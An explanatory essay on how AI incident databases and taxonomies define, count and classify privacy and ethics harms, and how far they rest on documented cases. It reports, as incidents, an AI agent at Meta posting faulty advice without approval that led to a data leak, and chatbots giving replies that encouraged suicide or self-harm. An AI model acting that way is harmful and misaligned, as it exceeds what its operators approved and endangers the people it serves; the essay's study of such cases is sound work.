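# Incident taxonomies for AI privacy and ethics harms, and how far they rest on documented cases

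## What AI incidents, harms and incident taxonomies are

An AI incident taxonomy is a set of categories for sorting events in which an AI system harmed someone or nearly did. In March 2026, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1471*, an AI agent at Meta reportedly posted faulty technical advice on a staff forum without anyone's approval. One employee is said to have acted on it, and for almost two hours sensitive company and user data was exposed to staff who weren't authorized to see it. Anyone who wants to learn from that event, or count others like it, needs a definition to decide whether it is an AI incident, and a taxonomy to classify it, for example as a privacy violation, a security failure, an AI error or a human mistake.

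### The basic terms

Harm is damage that has happened, such as an injury, a lost job or a leaked private record. Risk is how likely damage is and how severe it would be. An AI incident is an event in which an AI system contributed to harm. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident but has not yet done so.

A near miss is an event in which something had already started to go wrong but no harm resulted. In *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, Atherton and McGregor (2026) add that whatever stopped the harm must come from outside the system. They count an event as near harm if a robot moves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power, but usually not if the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, because a built-in safeguard worked. An event also counts as near harm if a bank employee stops a customer from sending money to a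 scammer who used a cloned voice, provided someone documented what happened.

People who work on incidents do not agree on whether near misses belong under the word "incident". *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) puts them there, while noting that no consensus definition had emerged by July 2025. A year later Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, still found a split. Most definitions written for policy require harm that has actually occurred, and broader ones admit events that only might have caused it. (Some laws define narrower categories of serious incident, with reporting duties attached.)

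AI safety borrowed the word "incident" from aviation but changed its meaning, which causes part of the confusion. In aviation, an accident involves substantial damage or loss of life, while an incident only raises the risk of an accident. In AI, "incident" usually covers both. The AI Incident Database's *Defining an "AI Incident"* illustrates the aviation distinction with a small cockpit fire, which is an incident if the crew quickly puts it out but an accident if it burns them in the process.

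The more important idea borrowed from aviation was the shared archive of failures. Aviation authorities have long kept such records, which, according to the same page, account for part of an 81-fold fall in deaths per passenger mile since 1970. Sean McGregor, a computer scientist, argued for a similar archive of AI failures in a 2020 paper. As Rodrigues, Resseguier and Santiago (2023) recount in *When Artificial Intelligence Fails*, McGregor thought the field lacked a "collective memory of failing" and built a database to supply one. The analogy with aviation is limited, because the US aviation database draws on flight logs and expert investigations, whereas AI incident databases draw mostly on the press. Aviation also has settled definitions, while computer scientists and philosophers still argue over what counts as artificial intelligence.

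### The three main databases

McGregor's project became the AI Incident Database, or AIID. Rodrigues and colleagues date its creation to 2019, and its public launch followed about a year later. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include companies, universities and civil society groups, paid for the early work. Another non-profit, the Responsible AI Collaborative, now runs the database, and human editors review each submission. The editors count an event as an incident if an AI system is implicated in it and people, property or the environment suffered an "alleged harm or near harm". They use "alleged" because they record what public sources claim and do not rule on whether every claim is true. An "issue" is a possible harm that has yet to occur or come to light, which is roughly what others call a hazard.

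The AIID counts incidents separately from reports, which are source documents such as news articles or court filings. Several reports may describe one incident. In March 2026 the database held 1,366 incidents drawn from 5,499 reports, or about four reports per incident, according to MIT tracker figures cited in *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026). Between May and July it added incidents numbered 1471 to 1618, starting with the Meta agent's leak (AI Incident Database, 2026). The ID numbers do not give a running total because editors retire some when they merge duplicates. Adding those 148 entries to the March figure gives a rough estimate of just over 1,500 incidents by the end of July.

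The AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) repository has a broader scope. Charlie Pownall, its managing editor, started it in June 2019 as a private project on the reputational risks of AI. It grew into a public resource that, according to OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, is independent of government and industry. Pownall and other contributors curate it by hand. Its 2025 definition of an incident, which Sidhu and colleagues reproduce, covers any sudden event that "causes or potentially causes harm" and that reaches the public as a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis. The 2023 definition did not mention harm. The repository has also held separate entries for issues, systems and flawed datasets. Agarwal and Nene (2025) report in *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* that it contained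 1,009 incidents and 411 issues in September 2024, more than two years ago.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body that sets widely used standards on AI policy, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, or AIM. An OECD expert group is developing it with support from the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, and the project entered its first phase in 2023, by the account in OECD's *AI Incidents*. Here software does most of what editors do elsewhere: language models read news coverage and label each event an incident, a hazard or unrelated. The definition they apply, set out in OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, covers any event or circumstance in which the "development, use or malfunction" of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four groups of harm:

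- injury or harm to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

Privacy has no line of its own in that list. It normally enters through the clause on rights.

At the start of December 2026, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 19,500 entries, more than ten times the AIID's total. The two totals measure different things, because AIM's includes hazards, a label its software applies broadly. One entry dated 1 December records a former OpenAI researcher's warning that superintelligent AI could one day cause asset prices to collapse. The AIID's editors would normally reject such an entry under their guide's presumption against forecasts and speculative scenarios. Gaps in press coverage affect all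 three collections.

### One leak under three definitions

A second leak at Meta shows how far the definitions diverge. In June 2026 the company suspended its Model Capability Initiative, which recorded employees' computer use to train AI models. The records, which included keystrokes, conversations and performance metrics, had become visible across the company, as Washenko (2026) reported in *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program...*

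AIM labels this an AI incident because, according to the OECD's *Meta Pauses AI Employee Monitoring Program After Internal Data Leak* (2026), collecting data and training on it led directly to privacy violations and distress among employees. A language model wrote that explanation, and it does not represent the OECD's official view. The OECD's definition allows that reading because it includes the development of an AI system as well as its use, and gathering training data is part of development.

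The same leak would probably not count under the AIID's rules. Atherton and McGregor exclude a very similar case, without naming a company, in which an AI programme exposes employee data because of conventional access controls and no AI component causes the exposure. Their test is whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system's action, output or omission. If ordinary file permissions failed at Meta, the leak would probably have happened anyway, and AI was only the purpose for which the company had collected the data.

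The AIAAIC definition seems to cover the leak, which was sudden, became public, disrupted a programme and harmed people. The definition doesn't require an AI system to have caused the incident. Past entries suggest that the repository's editors read its scope broadly. Agarwal and Nene found one entry for smog from the gas turbines at a data centre belonging to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and another for industrial waste from a Microsoft data centre. They object that neither resulted from an AI application. Their objection is fair if the purpose is to learn how AI systems fail, but weaker if the purpose is to record how the AI industry affects people.

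The March leak clearly meets the AIID's test because the agent's bad advice contributed to it, and OECD's *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident* (2026) shows that AIM lists it too. A researcher counting AI privacy incidents at Meta in the first half of 2026 would therefore get two from these leaks under the OECD's definition and probably one under the AIID's. The choice of definition matters more for privacy than for harms such as car crashes, because a self-driving car does its damage when it drives, while a company can violate someone's privacy by collecting data for a model it never trains.

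### What a taxonomy classifies

A taxonomy provides common terms for describing the events in a database so that they can be compared. It can cover what harm occurred, why it occurred, who was responsible and who was hurt. Few taxonomies cover all four, and much confusion comes from comparing two that cover different ones.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, focused on the harm. CSET's *Adding structure to AI Harm* lists categories such as harm to physical health, financial loss, biased treatment and violation of privacy. It distinguishes harm that occurred from harm that may occur, and tangible harm, meaning observable injury, loss or damage, from intangible harm. The second distinction matters for the March leak because a breach of privacy may leave nothing to observe. The employees who saw the data may have done nothing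 with it, and the people it describes may never find out.

A different scheme, called Goals, Methods, and Failures (GMF), covers causes. A coder using it records what the AI system was for, what technology it used and what technical failure caused the incident, and marks each answer as known or only potential. For the March leak, the goal is fairly clear: answering technical questions. The failure is harder to identify, because public accounts establish that the agent's advice was wrong and that it was posted without approval, but not what inside the system led to either.

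Responsibility can be classified by cause or by organisation. The MIT AI Risk Repository, a compilation of risks from published frameworks, sorts them by whether a human or an AI system caused them, whether the cause was intentional, and whether it arose before or after deployment. (It also has a separate scheme for subject matter, with seven domains and 24 subdomains.) In the Meta case an AI agent gave the advice and a human carried it out, so a coder could defensibly choose either as the cause. The AIID's records instead name the developer, which built or supplied the system, and the deployer, which put it to use. Meta was both. Naming a company in these fields does not mean that it broke the law or that anyone has proved a defect.

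The AI Incident Database (AIID) also records who was harmed. For the March leak, it lists Meta and Meta's users, so the company appears as developer, deployer and victim of the same event. For the June leak, the OECD lists workers as the affected group. Counting only harm types would put both leaks under privacy and miss this difference.

The AI Incident Database's *List of taxonomies* includes the CSET, GMF and MIT schemes, though nobody has applied any of them to every incident in the collection. Sidhu and colleagues regard this variety as mostly healthy. They think conflicting definitions cause friction because a definition can determine what a company must report, whereas several taxonomies can coexist if each describes a different aspect of an event. That seems right as long as users remember which aspect each taxonomy describes.

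### The dispute over real cases

Taxonomies also differ in where their categories come from. Some authors draft them from ethical principles, laws, policy documents and earlier research before classifying any events. Others read a set of reported incidents and build or revise the categories to fit. Hadan and colleagues (2025) argue that many existing taxonomies lack grounding in real incidents. Categories without that grounding may not help prevent the failures that actually happen.

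Defenders of drafted taxonomies argue that cases alone cannot show harms that are new, slow or unreported. A new harm has no cases yet, which is one reason CSET left its framework open to further categories. Slow harms are hard to record as events. In *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, a look back at the AIID's first two years, McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) described their own definition of an incident as "eventy". Submissions that did not meet it had built up in the review queue. As for unreported harms, the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research organisation, considers the publicly reported incidents in these databases "likely a small fraction of the total".

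A category that no case ever fits is still a problem, and it is hard to interpret. The harm it describes may not happen, or it may happen where nobody is reporting incidents. Sidhu and colleagues list the mismatch between categories of possible future risks and records of actual incidents as one of the field's open problems.

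## How a harm gets into a database, and what the counts mean

To tell whether an empty category reflects a rare harm or an unreported one, it helps to know how harms reach a database at all. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A simple classification of AI incident trajectories*, describe the route as a funnel with six filters, and a harm has to pass every one:

- Detection: somebody is in a position to notice the harm.
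- Attribution: somebody connects it with a failure of an AI system.
- Recording: somebody documents it, and the evidence is not lost.
- Disclosure and reporting: that evidence gets to a journalist or another person who makes it known.
- Capture: the editors or software behind the database find the published account.
- Scope: the event meets the database's definition of an incident.

### A deepfake and a medical photograph

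*Deepfakes, Phrenology, Surveillance, and More! A Taxonomy of AI Privacy Risks* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2024) mentions two cases that show how unevenly the filters work. In the first, the streamer QTCinderella publicly begged her followers in January 2023 to stop spreading links to a website that hosted realistic AI-generated pornography (deepfakes) of her and other women. She could see the harm, and nobody doubted that AI had produced the images. The website was a record, her plea disclosed the harm, and she already had an audience. The case also falls within the AIID's scope, because its guide counts a fake as an incident once someone circulates it and it damages a person's reputation.

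The other case began in 2022, when an artist in California found photographs that she believed came from her medical record in LAION, a public dataset that developers have used to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion. She has a rare condition that she preferred to keep private. Her case reached the press only because the dataset was open and she could find her pictures in it. Most people have no way to check whether a company has reused their data for training, so most harms of this kind probably never pass the first filter.

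The later filters are also hard to pass. The artist suspected that someone had stolen the image from her late doctor's files and that a scraper had then collected it from the internet. A journalist could reasonably treat that as a story about medical records rather than AI. Anyone who reports such a harm also has to draw attention to what they wanted to hide.

Even a well-publicised case may fall outside a database's scope. Because Atherton and McGregor require an AI system to help cause the harm, silent reuse of data would usually stay out of the AIID unless a model later reproduced the data or did something else harmful with it. The OECD's wider definition would cover more of these cases, but the OECD could record only the few that somebody has noticed.

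### Biases that multiply

Mengesha and colleagues list six biases, in visibility, detection, incentives to disclose, media interest, geography and language, and which victims are heard. They argue that these biases multiply on the way from a harm to a database entry. For example, a hypothetical harm with a 90% chance of passing each of the six filters would enter the database about 53% of the time, while one with a 50% chance at each would enter about 1.6% of the time. The second harm could be thirty times as common as the first and still produce fewer entries.

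Harms are most likely to be recorded when they are dramatic, obviously related to AI, and suffered by articulate English speakers. The same paper imagines a case at the other extreme, in which a lender somewhere that English isn't the main language uses a model that marks people down because of their postcode. No individual can afford to sue, no journalist covers it, and the lender eventually replaces the system without anyone having identified the pattern. This is covert profiling. Unlike in the case of the medical photographs, the victims may know that something happened to them, because a lender refused them. But they don't know why, so they can't attribute the refusal to the model.

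The recording of harms depends on a small number of people. By the time of the paper's latest version, the AIID had received 5,866 submissions, and 123 named contributors had sent in 4,932 of them, or 84%. Most of these contributors submit incidents they come across in articles, although some set up keyword alerts or search in other languages. The AIAAIC repository makes disclosure part of its definition of an incident.

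*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) acknowledges reporting bias but treats published incidents as reasonable data for testing risk frameworks. This seems right for finding out what kinds of harm exist, since one good case is enough to show that a kind exists. These incidents are a much weaker basis for saying which kinds are common.

### Where one incident ends and another begins

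When a report arrives at the AIID, an editor decides whether it describes a new incident. As a basic rule, a later article, lawsuit or regulator's notice about the same event becomes another report under the existing entry. Atherton and McGregor give the example of a robotaxi that blocks an ambulance. If a regulator later investigates, its notice goes under the original incident.

Editors match new reports to existing incidents by hand. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) proposed software that compares a new report's wording with existing incidents and ranks the likeliest matches for an editor to check. In a test on 815 incidents and 3,805 reports, using full descriptions as well as titles improved the ranking measures by 15 to 25 percentage points. Titles alone can mislead. In one of the paper's examples, a robot punctured a can of bear repellent in an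 Amazon warehouse, and one headline gave the number of workers treated (54) while another gave the number who went to hospital (24).

Repeated failures need a different rule. Suppose a chatbot reveals one user's home address in March and another user's in June. These are separate events, but writing up each in full would take editors a lot of time. McGregor and colleagues proposed the "variant" as a compromise between recording incidents in depth and recording all of them. A variant is a distinct incident that involves the same AI system as a known one, with substantially similar causes and substantially similar harms. All three conditions normally have to hold. Under the current guide, editors should link the incidents as related if nobody knows which system was involved. They may also create a full new incident if treating the event as a variant would hide something important, such as a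 different place or institutional response.

In counts of privacy incidents, a popular chatbot that harms thousands of people in the same way may appear as one incident with a handful of variants, while a few unrelated failures at small companies each get their own entry. The number of entries therefore measures the variety of documented failures at least as much as the number of people harmed.

Some harms have no clear boundaries. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) discusses the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of tax fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It isn't clear when the algorithm entered the decision process, so the incident has no obvious start. It has no obvious end either, because the accusations left families in severe financial difficulty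 and many children went into foster care. An editor could record one incident, or one for every family. The AIID has a single main entry, number 101.

Its guide now tells editors to date an ongoing episode from the first documented harm, and to use the date of a lawsuit only if they can find no better date. This is a sensible way to fill in a date field, but it means that harm lasting years appears as a single point on a chart.

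Influence campaigns raise a similar problem. Journalists often describe many pieces of disinformation as one continuing operation, so editors may lack the detail to separate them. When editors have that detail, the guide allows one entry for the campaign and another for a notable event within it, such as a deepfake of a particular person. Both entries can be useful to someone searching the database, but anyone adding up incidents will count the deepfake twice unless they notice that the entries are related.

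Paeth and colleagues consider harms to society among the hardest to record. One AIID entry concerns YouTube's recommendations, which reportedly showed more election-fraud content to users who already doubted the election. It is hard to say that any one viewer was injured, yet the combined effect could be serious. Missing facts make all of these decisions harder. Sometimes a company has the relevant logs but outsiders can't see them. If the system never kept logs, or someone destroyed them, even a legal duty to report would not recover the information.

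### How the OECD's software groups news

The OECD's monitor, AIM, makes the same decisions automatically. Its news supplier, Event Registry, processes over 150,000 articles a day and clusters those that seem to describe the same happening. The OECD's methodology then has several steps:

1. The software retrieves clusters tagged with AI-related concepts, such as machine learning or facial recognition.
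2. A small language model discards clusters that look irrelevant, and a larger one labels the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated events.
3. The models label the individual articles too, and if most articles disagree with the cluster's label, the label changes.
4. Another model writes a title, summary and other details from three articles, chosen partly by how highly their outlets rank in their own countries.
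5. The software compares the summary with those already in AIM and picks the ten most similar entries. A model decides whether any of them describes the same event. If none does, AIM gets a new entry.

AIM's weak point is that it collects articles about an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later ones are likely to appear as separate events. This suits a car crash, which newspapers cover at once and then mostly drop. But privacy cases often develop over months, as a leak leads to a complaint, then an investigation, then a fine. An AIID editor should attach all of these to one incident, whereas AIM may create several. Mengesha and colleagues also found that AIM picks up stories that aren't about a single incident, such as those about a trend or a vulnerability.

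AIM has the advantage of covering far more news than volunteers could read and applying the same procedure every day. Mengesha and colleagues argue that harms are so underreported that even a database that counts some incidents several times probably gives a reasonable lower bound for most types of harm. That may be true of totals, but it doesn't help much with trends, because a story that stays in the news longer produces more duplicates.

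### How much two databases overlap

Lee and colleagues checked how many of the AIID's privacy incidents were also in the AIAAIC repository, their main source. In August 2023 they found 151 AIID incidents containing the word "privacy" and drew a random sample of 50. Of these, 20 were out of scope because they did not involve an AI product or did not directly concern privacy. Of the remaining 30, 17 were in the AIAAIC repository and 13 were not.

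The paper reports those 13 missing cases as 26% of the sample. But the 20 irrelevant entries can't be used to measure coverage, so it is better to divide by the remaining 30, which gives 43%. Because the sample is small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 27% to 61%, by a standard calculation.

Lee and colleagues nevertheless judged the coverage good, because the AIAAIC repository held incidents similar to each of the 13, and their taxonomy already had categories for them. This was a fair conclusion for their purpose, because they wanted to know what types of privacy risk exist, and a second case of the same type adds little. Estimating how often a harm occurs would require the missing cases as well.

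The overlap also allows a rough estimate of how many cases neither collection holds, using a method epidemiologists apply to two incomplete lists of patients. If the AIAAIC repository contains 17 out of every 30 relevant cases in a separate list, it may contain about 57% of all the cases that either list could have picked up. Lee and colleagues confirmed 310 cases under its privacy label, which would imply a total of roughly 550. The true total is probably higher. The method assumes that the lists are independent, but both rely heavily on the press and tend to catch the same prominent stories. The label also misses some privacy cases, and the estimate excludes harms that never became public.

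### Why a count is not a rate

If a database records twice as many privacy incidents this year as last year, AI systems may have become more harmful. Or people may simply be using them twice as much, or journalists may have started paying attention. A count can't distinguish these explanations. A rate divides the harm by the extent of use, meaning the number of people, decisions or conversations that gave the harm an opportunity to occur. (Mengesha and colleagues call this "exposure".)

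Self-driving cars are a useful example because US regulators require companies to report certain crashes. In the April 2026 version of their paper, Mengesha and colleagues note that these reports rose 85%, from 526 in 2024 to 975 in 2025. They estimate that the distance driven doubled over the same period, from 78 million to 156 million miles. Dividing reports by distance gives about 6.7 reported crashes per million miles in 2024 and 6.3 in 2025, so the rate fell slightly even though the count rose.

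Even here the conclusion is uncertain, because the paper gives a range for each year's mileage. If the true figure was at the top of the range in 2024 and at the bottom in 2025, the rate rose from 6.1 to 6.7. The AIID had four matching entries in each year, so someone relying on it alone would have seen no change.

Shares of coverage can also mislead because a theme's share can fall while the number of reports about it rises. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts AIM's reports into 14 themes, including privacy, and tracks whether each theme's share of coverage is growing, declining or intermittent. If privacy reports rose from 100 one year to 150 the next, while a surge of stories about deepfakes pushed the total from 1,000 to 2,000, privacy's share would drop from 10% to 7.5%.

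*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insurance for AI agents, tries to compare incidents with use across frontier AI as a whole. It concludes that use is growing substantially faster, and that this holds under extensive changes to the assumptions. The paper acknowledges the weakness of its incident index, which combines harms that occurred, misuse that companies blocked and allegations in lawsuits. Its measure of use combines user numbers, spending and the volume of text that models process. This is some evidence against the idea that AI in general is becoming more harmful per use, but it can't show whether any particular harm, such as leaks of personal data, follows the same pattern.

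### Asking a question that data can answer

Mengesha and colleagues want analysts to begin with a narrower question. They consulted 42 people who work on AI risk and surveyed 44, many of them the same people. The tasks that survey respondents found hardest were knowing which risks were increasing and which were decreasing. The proposed remedy, called SORT, is a question with four parts:

- the subject, meaning who or what is at risk
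- the opportunity, meaning what brings the subject into contact with the possible harm
- the risk event, meaning the harm to count
- the timeframe

The question then takes the form "Among [subject] that [opportunity], how many [risk event] per [timeframe]?" A privacy version might be "Among people in Britain who enter health information into a chatbot, how many have it revealed to another user in a calendar year?" Changing "revealed to another user" to "used for training without consent" would produce a very different number, and the format makes that choice explicit.

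The analyst next estimates the harm and the extent of use separately. The best source for either is an authoritative record, such as the crash reports. Without one, the analyst can work out upper and lower limits from related data, or ask experts for a plausible range. Recorded incidents provide a minimum for the harm, but there is no automatic minimum for use. Under this method, the analyst gives no estimate if the top of the plausible range is more than a hundred times the bottom.

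Comparing the two trends gives one of four trajectories:

| Trajectory | Extent of use | Harm per use | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalating | Rising | Rising | Urgent attention, more monitoring and perhaps regulation |
| Mitigating | Rising | Falling | Continued monitoring |
| Concentrating | Falling | Rising | Protection for the people still affected |
| Receding | Falling | Falling | Keep doing what works |

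The label "mitigating" means that each use causes less harm than before. Total harm can still grow if use grows quickly enough, as happened with crash reports.

One advantage of looking at trends is that a constant bias cancels out. If a database catches 5% of cases every year, a doubling of entries means harm has doubled. But if publicity raises the share it catches from 5% to 10%, entries double even though nothing else has changed. The authors accept that reporting is often unstable in this way, and that the method can show that data are thin but cannot reveal a harm missing from the records altogether. For silent reuse of personal data, an analyst would probably have to stop without an answer, which would at least prevent anyone from reading a lack of entries as a lack of harm.

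### The chatbot and self-harm case

The paper's main worked example asks how many people in the United States, among those who use conversational AI for emotional support, receive responses that encourage suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or fail to discourage them, in a calendar year. A language model searched the databases for matching incidents. (How well such models agree with human coders is a separate problem.)

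In the latest version of the paper, matching AIID entries rise from 2 in 2024 to 12 in 2025, while the estimated number of harms rises from 2 to between 10,014 and 110,025. The estimate can grow so much faster because one entry may describe harm to one person or to a whole population of users. For 12 entries to total more than 10,000 people, at least one must describe large-scale harm, so the estimate depends heavily on how the analyst reads one or two reports.

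Duplicate entries exaggerate the increase in AIM's matches. The matches rise almost tenfold, from 8 in the first year to 77 in the second. Removing repeated entries leaves 1 case in the first year and 3 in the second, a threefold increase based on only four cases.

The final classification is "mitigating", with medium confidence, but the April version classified the same case as "escalating". That version found 17 AIID matches for 2025, compared with 12 in the final version, and put the harms suggested by AIM's entries at between 100,000 and a million. It estimated that the number of people using chatbots for emotional support had grown from 64 million to 88 million. No survey had asked about emotional support directly, so the estimate was based on the share of Americans who told the Pew Research Center that they used ChatGPT for entertainment or to learn new things.

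Even on the later figures, every count of harm grows much faster than 40%, so the new label must rest on a much higher estimate of growth in use or on giving the counts less weight. Either could be justified. Few people were looking for this harm in 2024, which makes that year's count a poor starting point, and companies strengthened their safeguards during 2025. But the classification reversed between versions of the same paper, so it seems safer to treat the direction as unsettled.

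Data from the companies would help, but what they publish may not be enough to answer the question. In October 2025 OpenAI stated that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations showing explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, which is over 1.2 million people. The April version used this figure as a proxy for harm. The figure counts people worldwide who may have been in danger in a single week, and doesn't measure how many received a harmful reply.

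### What people report on Reddit

Social media posts are another possible source, besides news reports. Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Move Fast and Mend Things*, used a language model to examine 5.7 million posts from 1,000 Reddit communities, written between January 2025 and June 2026. The model classified about 575,000 of them as describing AI harms, and the researchers had it build 12 categories and 47 subcategories from the posts themselves.

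Around 74,000 posts concern privacy, and they fall into four groups. In the first, people fear that their private conversations will leak. One person had used a chatbot as a therapist and still worried, after deleting the account, that the police would see the chats. The second group covers leaks of business data. In one post, a junior employee pasted more than 200 customer records into a chatbot while fixing a database query. In the third, people object to the use of personal data for training, often because the opt-out is hard to find or resets after an update. The fourth concerns surveillance, for example by a smart home device that had begun to comment on its owner's mood.

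Few of these events would interest a newspaper. People can post on Reddit without first persuading a journalist or an editor, so ordinary harms can become visible there quickly. When OpenAI replaced its GPT-4o model with GPT-5 in August 2025, posts expressing grief over the loss of an AI companion surged within days. They surged again in February 2026, when the company retired GPT-4o permanently. Rowe and colleagues assigned about 8,500 posts to this subcategory and found no direct equivalent in the expert taxonomies they reviewed.

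Their systematic comparison was with the MIT AI Risk Repository's categories, and they did not check the posts against AIID or AIM entries. News-based databases plausibly miss most of these events, but the study doesn't measure how many. Some would also fail the AIID's scope test however widely people reported them, such as fears of a leak that hasn't happened. The guide also excludes ordinary inconvenience, whereas "user frustration" is the study's largest category and applies to 45% of posts.

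The total of 575,000 is not a count of harms either. Two researchers checked a sample of the posts that the model had selected and found that about three in ten did not describe an AI harm. The filter was deliberately set to include too much rather than too little. Reddit's users are also disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated. Privacy makes up about 13% of the Reddit collection, compared with 5.92% of incidents in *RiskNet* (2026), a dataset drawn from news. A Reddit post can carry several labels and may express only a worry, so the gap does not show that the press underreports privacy.

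Social media mainly helps when victims know about a harm but no record of it reaches a reporter. It helps much less when victims haven't discovered the harm, as when their photographs are in a closed dataset without their knowledge. The Reddit users who complained about training had already discovered, or at least suspected, that a company was using their data.

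## Taxonomies drafted from principles, law and literature

A harm that no victim has discovered can still have a category if researchers write the categories before they look at any cases. Drafting a taxonomy in this way usually takes five steps:

1. Choose the sources, such as research papers, laws or company rules, and decide what to leave out.
2. Go through them and copy out every risk they name.
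3. Merge risks that differ only in wording.
4. Group the rest into categories and define each one.
5. Add examples, which may be real events, laboratory results or invented scenes.

Taxonomies drafted from principles, law and literature use real events mainly as illustrations, if at all. Researchers still build taxonomies this way. *LLM Harms* (Chen, Atkinson and colleagues, 2025) draws on 200 studies, selected from 1,986 search results, and ten interviews with safety engineers and policymakers.

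### Language models: workshops and a literature review

One of the most cited taxonomies of this kind came from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021) presents the long first version, and *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models* (Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues, 2022) presents a shorter, peer-reviewed one. The researchers held workshops to think of problems that language models had caused or might cause. They then looked for gaps by reading work in computer science, philosophy, gender studies and political science, as well as policy papers, civil society reports and some news articles.

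"Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models" (2021) and its 2022 version, "Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models", sort the risks into six areas, which are discrimination and hate speech, information hazards, misinformation, malicious uses, human-computer interaction, and environmental and socioeconomic harm. The 2021 version describes 21 risks and illustrates each with an invented exchange between a person and a model. The 2022 version also gives the total as 21, but it has headings for only 20 after some risks were merged and others split.

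Privacy appears in three of the six areas. Most privacy risks come under information hazards, which are harms from true information. A model may leak private data from its training text, or infer something private, such as a user's religion, from the way they write. Surveillance comes under malicious uses, and human-computer interaction covers the risk that people will confide too much in a chatbot that seems human.

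Each risk is labelled "observed" or "anticipated", and the 2022 headings contain ten of each. Leaking personal information was labelled observed because GPT-2 had given out phone numbers and email addresses. Inferring private traits, surveillance, scams and overreliance on chatbots were labelled anticipated.

"Observed" here means that someone had found evidence of the risk in a language model, and much of that evidence came from tests. In one, medical practitioners asked a chatbot built on GPT-3 whether a fictitious patient should kill themselves, and it answered "I think you should". A risk can therefore count as observed without any incident having occurred.

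The 2022 taxonomy leaves out harms from model training, from specific applications such as therapy chatbots, and from systems that handle images. A revised version in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023) covers generative AI more broadly, again by merging existing literature.

### AIR 2024: laws and company policies

Zeng and colleagues (2024) drew the risk categories in *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* from policies rather than research. They collected eight government policies from the European Union, the United States and China, and 16 policies from nine AI companies. The company policies mostly state what customers may not do with a model. The researchers read every line themselves instead of using language models, whose output might have included risks that were not in the policies.

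The researchers merged overlapping risks from different documents. For example, OpenAI's policy banned tailored legal, medical or financial advice without review by a qualified professional. Google's policy for its Gemma models banned the unlicensed practice of any profession, and named accounting as well. The researchers put the shared risks under "advice in heavily regulated industries" and kept accounting as a separate detailed risk. Repeating this across all 24 documents produced 314 detailed risks, which they grouped into 45 categories, then 16, then four.

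Of the 314 risks, 72 concern privacy. The researchers produced these by combining every kind of privacy violation with every type of sensitive data, so the same act counts once for health data and again for location data. They produced 60 discrimination risks in a similar way. These combinations make up 42% of the list, so 314 is not a count of the risks that lawmakers or companies thought worth naming.

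*AIR-Bench 2024* (2024) uses the categories to test models. However, the underlying documents keep changing. OpenAI's 2024 policy dropped some prohibitions from its 2023 policy, including one on military use. President Trump revoked the main American source, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, in January 2025.

### The MIT AI Risk Repository: other taxonomies

Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) based *The AI Risk Repository* on existing taxonomies. Their first search returned 17,288 records, of which 43 documents qualified. They have since added 31 more, so the version published in the journal *Patterns* in 2026 covers 74 documents, which together list 1,725 risks.

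The researchers sorted the risks by subject, starting with the categories in the 2022 taxonomy by Weidinger and colleagues. When risks didn't fit, they changed the categories and tried again. The risks that most often didn't fit concerned failures of AI systems, attacks on their security, and competition or weak governance. This process produced the current scheme of seven domains and 24 subdomains. They developed the repository's separate scheme for causes in the same way, starting from a 2016 taxonomy by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy.

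Such a merger is useful because frameworks can use the same word for different things. One uses "privacy" for the risk that a model leaks its training data, and another uses it for freedom from government surveillance. The repository puts leaks under "privacy and security", in a subdomain that also covers obtaining and inferring sensitive information, and it puts surveillance under "malicious actors and misuse".

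Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested whether outsiders would sort risks the same way. They also excluded documents about a single category of risk, so a taxonomy of privacy risks alone would not qualify, however many real cases it drew on.

### CSET's framework: concepts adjusted by cases

CSET's AI Harm Framework comes somewhere between a drafted taxonomy and one built from cases. Its authors developed it while annotating about 100 incidents from the AIID over a year, and refined their definitions as they went. Under the framework, an AI harm requires four things:

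- a person, group, organisation, place or thing that is affected
- harm that happened or could have happened
- a direct link between that harm and the behaviour of an AI system
- an AI system, however the user of the framework defines one

All four have to be present. A driverless train's collision with a wall in Delhi in 2017 lacks the third, because staff had not applied the brakes after maintenance. A self-driving Uber's fatal collision with a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 qualifies, because the car's software did not reliably recognise jaywalkers as pedestrians.

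The framework separates realised from potential harm. If a self-driving car runs a red light and hits someone, it is a harm event. If the person jumps clear at the last second, it is a near miss. If the junction is empty, it is a harm issue, because the same fault could plausibly hurt someone later. Near misses also count as harm issues.

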